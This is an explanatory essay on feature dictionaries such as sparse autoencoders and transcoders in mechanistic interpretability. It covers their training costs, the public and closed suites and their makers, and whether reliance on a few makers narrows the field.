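# Who trains feature dictionaries for large AI models, and whether this narrows interpretability research

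## What a feature dictionary is, and why its maker might matter

A feature dictionary is a learned set of directions that researchers use to describe a neural network's internal state. At any moment, that state is a long list of numbers that nobody can read directly. With a dictionary, a researcher can rewrite the list as a sum of a few directions, some of which match things a person can name, such as Hebrew script or the Golden Gate Bridge. Feature dictionaries have been a standard tool since about 2023 in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs.

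The widely used dictionaries for large models come from a few companies. Only the developer can make one for a model with closed weights, because training a dictionary requires access to the model's internal states. This could narrow the field. If most people study large models through dictionaries that a few companies chose to build, they may stop developing other ways of breaking a network into parts. Most of the field's work would then rest on one method (a methodological monoculture), and a flaw in that method would affect most results at once. How serious this worry is depends partly on how much of a dictionary's content comes from the network and how much comes from the way the dictionary was trained.

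### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Any vector the network computes along the way is called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer consists mainly of an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which at any given layer equals the initial token vector plus everything the earlier parts have added.

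Inside an MLP, the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, so the choice of axes matters. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind. The residual stream has no neurons in this sense, because one could rotate all its axes and adjust the weights to match without changing what the network computes.

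Interpreting a network one neuron at a time, the most obvious approach, often works poorly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Some recent work, however, finds the neurons inside MLPs easier to interpret than their reputation suggests. According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It can do so by giving each feature its own direction, since a high-dimensional space has room for many directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Two such features interfere slightly when both are active, but this does little harm if each is rarely active.

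Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in small networks trained to compress 20 features of decreasing importance into five numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features active less often, the network began to store more than five, in directions no longer at right angles, which a purely linear network never did.

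Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without it, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition to undo. Elhage and colleagues did not settle on one definition of "feature", and thought it important not to do so too early. Every entry in the feature dictionaries that followed is a direction, so in practice "feature" came to mean a direction.

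### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: break it into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. The first step, decomposition, splits a network's activations or weights into parts that a person can try to understand one at a time. A bad split spoils the other two steps. If superposition is real, the split also needs more parts than the activation has dimensions, which rules out older techniques such as principal component analysis.

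Researchers most often build a feature dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network, on a model's activations. An encoder takes an activation x and computes a much longer list of numbers, z = σ(Ex + b), where the function σ sets most entries to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + c. The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary. Each column is a direction, and the matching entry of z is the amount of that direction in x̂.

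McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, call the dictionary's entries latents, to distinguish them from the features the model itself is supposed to contain. The number of latents is the dictionary's width, and the average number active at once is its L0. Gemma Scope 2 is a suite, a set of dictionaries covering many layers of a model family, in this case Google's Gemma 3. Its SAEs have widths from about 16,000 to about a million and L0 targets from 10 to 150.

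Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight λ sets how much error the trainer will accept in exchange for fewer active latents. Early SAEs used the L1 penalty, the sum of the sizes of the entries of z. Counting the non-zero entries would be closer to the goal, but the count's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Among later designs, JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and penalise the count using an approximate gradient, while TopK SAEs keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. Trainers usually also fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise training could lower the L1 penalty without making z any sparser, by shrinking its entries and lengthening the directions to compensate.

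Neither term of the loss measures whether the parts are meaningful or how the model later uses the activation. Researchers hope that sparse parts will also be meaningful, but Sharkey and colleagues doubt this holds once training pushes hard for sparsity.

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its latents therefore describe a computation, while an SAE's latents describe a state. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, and researchers train all the layers together. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and traced how latents affected one another on single prompts. The substitute matches the original model closely only when researchers add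 corrections for each prompt. Barez and colleagues report that without these corrections, it agreed with the original model's top prediction on only about half of the prompts.

### One activation, two descriptions

Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions, with "red" along (1,0) and "triangle" along (0,1). A red triangle gives the activation (1,1). A dictionary that contains both directions can represent this activation as their sum, while one that contains the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) can represent it with a single latent. Both representations are exact, up to rounding.

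| Description of (1,1) | Reconstruction error | Active latents | L1 penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × (1,0) + 1 × (0,1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

Either penalty is smaller for the diagonal, so training favours it. But we can't tell from the activation alone which description is right. A single "red triangle" latent is the better description if the model treats red triangles as one kind of thing, such as a road sign, but if the model goes on to use colour and shape separately, the latent hides that. The training objective therefore helps determine which parts a researcher finds. *Tree SAE* (2026) illustrates the problem with the same red triangle, and *MetaSAEs* (2026) attributes it to a loss that does not directly penalise blended latents.

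Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the difficulty can persist even when a dictionary has room for many directions and red things also turn up without triangles. An SAE with three latents might be trained on three features at right angles, where the first two often occur together and the third is rare. The SAE can give each feature its own latent, or it can use the third latent for the combination of the first two and leave out the rare feature. As an illustration, if λ is 0.1, the penalty is L1, and every feature has strength 1, the second option lowers the loss by about 0.06 each time the pair appears and raises it by about 0.9 each time the rare feature appears. Leaving out the rare feature therefore gives a lower loss whenever it occurs less than roughly a fifteenth as often as the pair.

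A wider dictionary helps, but Till expected many of the extra latents to represent further combinations. His evidence came from Anthropic's early dictionaries. At a width of 512, one latent responded to the word "the" in mathematical prose. At 16,384, there were separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Anthropic's researchers suggested that the wider dictionaries were getting closer to the model's own fine-grained features, but the pattern looked to Till like an artefact of the penalty.

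Toy experiments can check this because the experimenter knows the true features. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained a four-latent SAE on four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature could occur only alongside another, the latents for those two became entangled. The same effect appears in language models. A latent for "starts with S" can stay at zero on the word "short" because a latent for "short" already includes the S direction. Anyone who relies on the first latent to detect words that start with S will miss some.

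The trainer chooses the encoder design as well as the penalty. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that each design is built on a different assumption about how a model arranges concepts. A JumpReLU latent responds on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. A TopK encoder allows the same number of active latents for every input, which suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions. They write that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". People who download a dictionary inherit these choices from whoever trained it.

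### The argument in five links

This is far from enough to show that a few makers are narrowing a whole field. The argument for that claim has five steps, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Dictionaries for large models are costly. Compute budgets and training reports can test this. McDougall and colleagues, who make them, describe good suites as costly next to probes (simple classifiers that look for one chosen concept) and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour).

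2. Because of the cost, few organisations make them. The evidence here is a census of released dictionaries and their makers. A short list would not prove that cost is the reason, since closed weights would also keep outsiders away.

3. Other researchers therefore build on those few. The methods sections of papers bear on this, as do download counts and the requirements of common software. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for tracing computations in open models. The library, *circuit-tracer*, starts from a model that already has trained transcoders, so somebody has to have made them. A released dictionary that most researchers use for a given model, instead of training their own, is a reference dictionary.

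4. Rival decompositions are neglected as a result. Grant records, the project lists of mentorship programs and the labs' own statements are the places to look. This is the hardest link to establish, because a method can crowd out others by working better, or through personal influence. agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, an undated opinion essay, credits much of the SAE's popularity to one energetic mentor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The essay also mentions a group under Lee Sharkey that gave up on SAEs and turned to decomposing weights, so at least one rival found people to work on it.

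5. An error in the shared method then spreads. Experiments that compare dictionaries with one another, or with a known answer, bear on this. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) supplies a candidate error. An SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features together, and by that paper's estimate most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

These links may not hold. People who use a released dictionary don't have to train their own. If they put the compute they save into rival methods, a few makers who release their dictionaries would broaden the field. Dictionaries from different makers can also share a flaw. If a hundred groups each trained their own SAE with the same loss, all of the SAEs could end up with the red-triangle latent.

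### Production, use and ideas

Interpretability research can be concentrated in production, if few organisations train the dictionaries, or in use, if most studies rely on the same few dictionaries or models. In their survey, Barez and colleagues name Google's two Gemma Scope suites as the main open resources for models above 10 billion parameters. They also note that most evidence about SAE designs comes from the Llama and Gemma model families, which could be true even if every group trained its own dictionaries.

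A monoculture is a concentration of ideas, in which most researchers share one picture of what a network's parts are. Sharkey and colleagues called sparse dictionary learning, the family that includes SAEs and transcoders, the most popular approach to decomposition without labelled concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) goes further and describes current approaches to recovering concepts as instances of sparse dictionary learning. The paper mainly studies SAEs built on the assumption that concepts are directions.

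One group can develop a type of feature dictionary and another can train it at scale. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) was funded partly by grants from AI Safety Support and the Long-Term Future Fund, and Yale University provided computing power. The paper credits a conversation with Joshua Batson, whom *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists under Anthropic, with originally prompting the work. Google later trained transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Criticism of dictionary methods also comes from both inside and outside the AI companies. Researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among many others, co-authored *Open Problems*, which includes a long list of faults in sparse dictionary learning. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, compiled it for the funder Schmidt Sciences.

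## What it costs to train dictionaries

The argument's first premise, that dictionaries for large models are costly to train, is true of only some dictionaries. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trained small SAEs in about 13 minutes each on one H100, a common Nvidia data-centre processor. Google's first Gemma Scope suite took the equivalent of about 46,000 hours on the same processor. Most of what an outside group might want to train would take an amount of computing time between these two.

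### Counting operations

Training a dictionary requires running the model on text to produce activations and fitting the dictionary to them. Engineers estimate the compute for both with rules of thumb. Running a model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about 6, because computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations as the run itself. An SAE's encoder and decoder together have about 2 × hidden size × width parameters, where the hidden size is the number of dimensions in an activation.

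An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, but real programs reach only part of that peak. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Rental prices differ between providers and contracts, so the cost estimates here assume round prices of $3 per H100-hour and $20 a month for each terabyte of cloud storage.

### Gemma Scope's bill

Gemma Scope came out in July 2024, with SAEs for every layer of two models in the Gemma 2 family. In the launch announcement, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the company put the computing at about 15% of what it had spent on training Gemma 2 9B. That comparison leaves out the cost of the labels that a larger model produced for the 9B model to learn from. Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion parameters and learned from 8 trillion tokens:

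6 × 9 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ operations

Fifteen per cent of this is 6.5 × 10²² operations. That comes to about 46,000 H100-hours, or just under $140,000.

In the technical report *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) instead compared their compute with GPT-3's, writing that they had used over 20% of the compute needed to train that model. OpenAI's total for GPT-3 was about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²². The two comparisons therefore agree to within a few per cent.

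The technical report also lists the width, layers and token count of each kind of SAE, so we can check the total compute by adding up the individual SAEs. Training one SAE of each kind would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations altogether. Google released over 2,000 SAEs, roughly five of each kind at different levels of sparsity, which brings the total to about 6 × 10²² operations.

By this breakdown, about four-fifths of the compute went to the extra levels of sparsity. Within a single set, about 30% of the operations went to six SAEs that have a million latents each. A simpler release would have needed far less compute. Training one SAE with 16,000 latents at each of the 126 sites in Gemma 2 9B (three per layer) takes about 260 H100-hours on the 4 billion tokens that Google used for that width.

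Google also saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations. Renting that much storage would cost an outsider about $450,000 a month, more than three times the whole compute bill. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained over a trillion parameters and stored about 110 petabytes, which would cost $2.2 million a month at the same price. Google used its own chips and disks, so these are estimates of what an outsider would pay, not what Google spent.

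### One suite for a 27-billion-parameter model

Few outside groups need 2,000 SAEs. A more typical aim might be one per layer of a good open model. Suppose the model has 27 billion parameters, 64 layers and a hidden size of 5,120. Suppose also that each SAE has 81,920 latents, 16 times the hidden size, and trains on a billion tokens.

- Dictionary parameters: 2 × 5,120 × 81,920 × 64 ≈ 54 billion
- Running the model: 2 × 27 billion × 1 billion ≈ 0.5 × 10²⁰ operations
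- Training the SAEs: 6 × 54 billion × 1 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations
- Total: about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 260 H100-hours

The compute costs about $800. The suite has twice as many parameters as the model it describes, but it trains on far less text. Google trained Gemma 3 27B, a model of the same size, on 14 trillion tokens, which took about 6,000 times as many operations as training this suite would.

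The result depends heavily on three choices: the width, the number of tokens and the number of settings tried.

| Version of the suite | Operations | H100-hours | Compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 260 | $800 |
| Four times the width | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 940 | $2,800 |
| Eight times the tokens | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 2,100 | $6,300 |
| Twelve training runs on the same activations | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 2,800 | $8,300 |
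| All three changes | 1.2 × 10²³ | 87,000 | $260,000 |

Training still costs less than $10,000 with any one of these changes, but all of them together raise the cost to nearly twice that of Gemma Scope because their effects multiply.

None of the three is excessive. Eight billion tokens was the usual amount for Gemma Scope. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) needed twelve runs to compare four variants of one SAE design at a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, training each variant from three random seeds on 300 million tokens. Only 7 of the 34 quality measures distinguished the variants with confidence. On most of the others, scores varied much more between seeds, or between points in the same run, than between variants. If a trainer runs each setting once and keeps the dictionary with the best score, the choice therefore depends largely on the random seed.

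Searching for good settings at one layer can take more compute than training dictionaries for the whole model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that most single-layer transcoders took about 3 hours each on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. All the runs and sweeps at one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 H200-hours, roughly twice the 140 or so needed to train five transcoders on every layer. In testing, one set of probing tests needed about 75 H200-hours just to collect activations, and a separate evaluation used 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude as a judge.

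### Producing the activations

In the 27-billion-parameter example, running the model accounts for only a seventh of the operations. By contrast, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that producing Mistral-7B's activations for a million tokens took about 25 times as long as training the dictionary on them. They used an SAE variant that groups latents together, but this is not the main reason for the gap.

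The number of dictionaries that share each run of the model matters more. Dalili and Mahdavi trained at one layer. In the 27-billion-parameter model, one layer's SAE needs about 5 billion operations per token, while running the model needs 54 billion. A group that trains at one layer uses about eleven times as much compute to produce activations as to train the SAE. If it trains at all 64 layers at once, the same run of the model supplies activations for every SAE, and training takes six times as much compute as producing the activations.

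The Mistral figure is higher than it needed to be, because Dalili and Mahdavi timed a full pass through the model although they needed only layer 8 of 32. Stopping the model early would have saved much of the compute. Even so, training dictionaries has an economy of scale. By the same arithmetic, an SAE trained as part of a full 64-layer suite takes about a tenth as much compute as the same SAE trained alone, if the lone trainer runs the whole model. This favours organisations that train whole suites and gives everyone else a reason to download an existing suite.

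To get the saving, a group has to train all the layers together or keep the activations for later. Training the example's 54 billion parameters together takes about 860 gigabytes of memory, because an ordinary training setup holds about 16 bytes per parameter (the weight, its gradient and two running averages, at four bytes each). That is more than ten H100s can hold, but two servers with eight H100s each could do the training in about 17 hours at 40% utilisation.

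Keeping the activations takes disk space. At two bytes per number, the example produces

1 billion × 5,120 × 64 × 2 bytes ≈ 655 terabytes

and storing this for a month would cost about $13,000, sixteen times the compute bill. Running the model again would cost about $110. At these prices a small group should rerun the model whenever it can, or store one layer at a time, which needs only about 10 terabytes.

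Lieberum and colleagues, by contrast, calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them, and they expected this to hold in general. It does not hold at the rental prices assumed here. Activations for eight billion tokens from one site in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, which would cost about $730 to store for ten days. Running the model over those tokens again would take about 100 H100-hours, or $300, and would also yield the activations at every other site. Google's own costs may well differ. Storing activations also let the team retrain SAEs at will and vary the sparsity without fixing every setting in advance.

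Compression reduces the storage needed to train a dictionary. In *CLT-Forge*, an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) shrank the stored activations for one run from about 20 terabytes to about 4 by rounding each number to eight bits and then compressing the files. The rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%, so the dictionary was trained on slightly inaccurate data. In their tests, reading stored activations was faster than recomputing them, and storing them saved training time overall once a run had reused each activation enough times.

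### Dictionaries that span layers

A cross-layer transcoder takes much more compute to train than a set of single-layer ones, because each latent needs a separate decoder for every layer it writes to. A model with L layers needs L encoders but L(L + 1)/2 decoders. Going from 16 layers to 64 multiplies the encoders by 4 and the decoders by about 15, if the width at each layer stays the same. The number of parameters and the number of operations in a naive implementation therefore both grow roughly with the square of the number of layers.

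For the 27-billion-parameter model, with 81,920 latents at each layer, a cross-layer transcoder would have about 900 billion parameters instead of 54 billion. Training it on a billion tokens would take about 3,800 H100-hours, or $11,500, which a modest grant could cover. Getting enough memory would be harder, because at 16 bytes per parameter the transcoder would fill about 180 H100s before any data was loaded. The job would need a large cluster for about a day and someone who could keep its GPUs busy.

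McDougall and colleagues reduced these computing requirements in three ways. They used sparse kernels, low-level routines that skip latents whose value is zero. Only a small fraction of latents are active on any token, so the number of operations grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers, so they split the decoder weights across many devices. They also divided the data among devices as little as possible, because devices that hold copies of the same weights must constantly exchange gradients.

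The third saving came from building each multi-layer model out of single-layer SAEs the team had already trained. Joining these directly gave many duplicates, since neighbouring layers often contain latents for nearly the same concept. The team therefore picked latents layer by layer, starting with the earliest, and each time it picked one, it excluded the most similar latent in each later layer. Training then began with many latents active at once and lowered the number gradually over 50,000 steps. The decoder directions of one such model were still fairly close to their starting values at the end of training, which suggests that much of the final dictionary came from the single-layer SAEs. Even with these savings, Google trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models in the Gemma 3 family, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

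Researchers outside the large companies have also trained a dictionary for a model of the same size. Draye and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens, with 65,536 latents at each of 16 layers. The run took 17 hours on one server with eight H100s, and renting the server for that long would cost about $400. They believe theirs was the first open-source implementation to train a cross-layer transcoder for a language model of that size.

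Their library also skips inactive latents, but only once this saves time. Looking up individual latents adds overhead, so ordinary dense multiplication is faster early in training, when many latents are active. For dictionaries 32 times as wide as the activation, the sparse method is faster once fewer than about 100 latents are active. In the Llama run, the average number of active latents had fallen below 100 by a third of the way through training.

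### Small dictionaries and second-hand ones

The 13-minute runs of Brzozowski and Chung covered one layer of Pythia 160M or Gemma 2 2B, with 50 million tokens and widths from about 4,000 to 65,000. Renting the card for each run would cost about 65 cents. Their method brought similar improvements when they trained on 500 million tokens, so the short runs seem to have been informative for comparing methods. Other groups spend more. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one SAE for a language model took about 24 hours on an A100, the generation of card before the H100, but one person with one card can still do this.

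Starting from a released dictionary can cost even less. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a way to upgrade an existing SAE by replacing its activation function with a more flexible one. The new SAE first learns to imitate the old one, which takes a few minutes at most, and then trains on another 20.5 million tokens, about 4% of the number used to train the original. The whole upgrade takes between a few minutes and an hour and a half on an RTX 5090 gaming card. Google similarly saved money by continuing to train its existing Gemma 3 SAEs, instead of starting again, when it adapted them to the chat versions of the models.

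These shortcuts let a small group modify a dictionary with little compute by reusing somebody else's directions, but the group has little reason to expect the result to contain different parts from the original. A group that wants an independent second opinion on a model needs the full amount of compute to train a new dictionary.

### The price of completeness

In May 2024, Anthropic announced that it had extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The company wrote that these were a small subset of the concepts the model had learned, and that finding all of them with the techniques of the time would be "cost-prohibitive" because it would take far more computation than training the model had.

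Anthropic gave no figure for this, but the example model shows how it could be true. Google DeepMind thought it likely that a language model can detect millions or even billions of features. Training a billion latents on one layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, with 8 billion tokens, would take about 4.9 × 10²³ operations and cost about $1 million. Doing so for all 64 layers would cost about $66 million and take about 14 times as many operations as training Gemma 3 27B did.

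Skipping inactive latents would reduce the compute needed, although the encoder would still have to score every latent to find the active ones. Training on more data would increase it again. If 100 latents are active on each token, 8 billion tokens give a billion latents an average of 800 examples each, and rare latents would get far fewer. It is also unclear what "all the features" would mean. If Till is right that wider dictionaries keep adding combinations of features they already have, there may be no width at which a dictionary is complete.

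The statement about Claude 3 Sonnet therefore doesn't show that useful dictionaries are out of reach. Anthropic said its dictionary was incomplete, but its researchers still found latents in it that changed the model's behaviour when amplified.

### Money, skill and access

Cost is a strong barrier only to exhaustive suites, and it may explain why few organisations release anything as thorough as Gemma Scope. It doesn't prevent an outside group from training a basic suite. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, training one SAE per layer costs between about $800 and $10,000 in compute, and the builders' wages will usually come to more. A suite reaches six figures only if it has several widths, several levels of sparsity and billions of training tokens, and a grant can pay for even that.

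How much training a given budget buys depends on engineering skill. An SAE is a shallow network that trains quickly, so it is hard to supply data fast enough. A batch of 4,096 activations from Gemma 2 9B takes up 59 megabytes, and eight of Google's TPU v3 chips finished such a batch every 45 milliseconds when training an SAE with 131,000 latents, so each training job used more than a gigabyte of data a second. Lieberum and colleagues built servers that read each part of the data once and passed it to every job working on the same layer. With these servers, the chips ran at about 51% of their peak speed.

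By the counting rule, dense training of the Llama 3.2 transcoder would have taken about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, so its eight H100s ran at no more than about 8% of their peak, compared with the 40% assumed in the calculations above. Part of the gap must come from cross-layer transcoders being harder to train efficiently than single-layer SAEs. But a group running at 8% pays five times as much for the same computation as one running at 40%.

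Companies that train large models start with an advantage in skill. Anthropic said the engineering and scientific experience it gained from training Claude made its large dictionaries possible. It also tuned its methods on small, affordable runs, using the approach developers use to predict a large model's performance from smaller ones. Draye and colleagues note that companies such as Anthropic do not release their training frameworks, and that most open code lacks efficient ways to spread the work over many cards. They built their own library to try to fill that gap. A grant can therefore also provide expertise by paying engineers to write software that other groups can use for free, though this takes longer than renting a cluster.

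A larger budget does not give researchers access to closed weights, because customers of a closed model normally receive only its output. This barrier has little to do with the model's size. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) needed only two H200s for its original experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, which has open weights. The same researchers could not do this with Claude unless its developer gave them the weights or ran the training for them on its own machines.

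## Which dictionaries exist and who made them

Google, Alibaba, a group at a Chinese university, several smaller organisations and many individuals have released dictionaries for open models of up to about 35 billion parameters. For closed frontier models, the publicly described dictionaries come from the models' developers, who have not released them. The argument's second premise, that few organisations make dictionaries, is therefore true of closed models but largely false of small open ones. The premise also holds for very large suites of dictionaries, because Google made most of the latents in them.

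### The main public suites

Four large suites of feature dictionaries cover every layer of at least one model. Google DeepMind made two of them, for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University made Llama Scope for one of Meta's models. Alibaba's Qwen Team described the fourth, for the company's own open models, in *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

| Suite | Maker and date | Models | Type | Widths | Latents (millions) |
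|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google, July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers; 27B, three layers | SAEs; transcoders for 2B | 16,000 to 1 million | over 30 |
| Llama Scope | OpenMOSS, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | SAEs and transcoders | 32,000 and 128,000 | 21 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google, December 2025 | Gemma 3 from 270M to 27B, all layers | SAEs, transcoders and multi-layer dictionaries | 16,000 to 1 million | 420 |
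| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba, 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models from 1.7B to 35B, all layers | SAEs | 32,000 to 128,000 | 26 |

The last column counts each dictionary at only one level of sparsity, because makers often release several versions that differ only in sparsity. For Gemma Scope 2, it includes only the SAEs and transcoders that Google trained at every layer. The five model sizes have 188 layers in total. Each layer has SAEs at three sites and a transcoder, each in two widths that together have about 279,000 latents. Google trained one set for the base models, which have only learned to continue text, and another for the chat versions.

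For Google's first suite, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on only 3 of the 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B and, among chat models, on only 3 layers of the 9B. The second suite, by McDougall and colleagues, filled both gaps. It also includes crosscoders, dictionaries in which one latent can have a direction in several layers, trained on four layers of every model. Google DeepMind (2025) said that, to its knowledge, the second suite was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Both suites have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse them, even commercially, with credit.

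The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* describe only the residual stream, while Google's also describe the outputs of the attention modules and MLPs. The release contains 544 SAEs in 14 groups, two for each of seven models. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these Alibaba trained some SAEs 64 times as wide as the activation. The SAEs describe the base version of every model except Qwen3.5-27B, for which they describe the chat version.

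The Qwen Team trained its SAEs on in-house pretraining data, and Google trained most of Gemma Scope on text similar to the pretraining data of the first Gemma models. Outsiders usually have to use public text. So even after a developer publishes a model's weights, it keeps the advantage of being able to train dictionaries on the kind of text the model learned from.

In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues added another suite for Alibaba's models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, covering the chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. For the two smaller models, they trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of each layer. They still described the supply of open SAEs as limited.

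### Single layers and independent trainers

Many other releases cover only a layer or two. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x* under the permissive MIT licence. It contains SAEs for layers 23 and 29 of Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 262,000 latents. EleutherAI trained them on about 8.5 billion tokens of RedPajama, a public collection of web text. It had planned more SAEs for the older Llama 3 8B, but only the one for layer 24 had finished training when it wrote the description of *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*. The others were early checkpoints.

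Goodfire, an interpretability company, released one SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and one for Llama 3.3 70B in January 2025. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* reports that the 8B model's SAE covers layer 19 and has about 91 active latents, while the 70B model's covers layer 50 and has about 121. OpenAI's public SAEs are for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters.

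Individuals and a small company have trained dictionaries for newer models, usually one layer at a time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced SAEs by Adam Karvonen for the middle layers of four Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, and one by Bartosz Cywiński for Olmo 3 32B. The company, Kroonen AI, trained an SAE for Qwen 3.5 9B on a gaming card in about four hours (*Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, 2026). It has 16,384 latents, was trained on the MLP output at layer 16, and is available under an Apache 2.0 licence.

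One Hugging Face user went much further with *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which covers all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The user built it to help train a small draft model, which speeds up a large model by proposing tokens for it to accept or reject. The suite differs from the company releases in three ways.

- **Data:** The SAEs saw 110 million tokens each, all from coding tasks. Google used between 4 and 16 billion tokens for each SAE in Gemma Scope, or roughly 36 to 145 times as many, and drew them from general text.
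- **Width:** Each SAE has 40,960 latents. Alibaba's for Qwen3.5-27B, which has the same number of layers and the same activation size, have twice as many. Google's widest SAEs for Gemma 3 27B have about a million.
- **Testing:** The user reports that the reconstructions miss between 6% and 23% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. Masking the top 1,000 code latents reduced draft acceptance by 18.3%, while masking random latents had almost no effect.

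That last result is good evidence that the latents matter for the user's intended task, but it doesn't show that they would be useful for studying topics such as deception or medical advice. Continuing to train on code may have made the suite narrower. The user kept the checkpoints from 50 million tokens because they reconstruct the model's reasoning text better, with a loss of 8.5% on the user's measure versus 16% for the final version.

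Google tested its dictionaries more broadly than Kroonen AI did. McDougall and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the model and measured how much worse it became at predicting text. They also had a language model write an explanation of each latent they tested, then use the explanation to predict which passages would activate the latent. In several groups of dictionaries, they released versions of one width and sparsity combination trained from different random seeds, so users can check how much a finding depends on the seed. Kroonen AI gives the final training loss and reports that every latent was active, but neither shows that the latents are meaningful.

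Not every company tested its release the way Google did. The Qwen Team mostly demonstrated its SAEs in use. In one example, the model answered an English prompt with Chinese text mixed in. The team found a strongly active latent for Chinese, and suppressing it stopped the mixing. A case like this shows that a latent can be useful, but it gives little evidence about the tens of thousands of others in the same dictionary.

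### Closed models

Lieberum and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that some of the leading work with SAEs used proprietary models, which made it harder for other researchers to build on. The three largest Western developers have described different amounts:

- **Anthropic** has described dictionaries for several Claude models. They include the one with millions of latents for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and a later crosscoder with 10 million latents, which its researchers also used to study attention heads.
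- **OpenAI** described an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4 in 2024. What it released was the much smaller set for GPT-2 small.
- **Google** has published dictionaries only for its open Gemma models. Neither of its two technical reports describes one for Gemini, its closed model family.

Outsiders can read about the latents that Anthropic and OpenAI chose to present, but they can't run the dictionaries on new text or train another one to see whether it finds the same latents. As a result, only the developer of each dictionary can check it.

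### The largest open models

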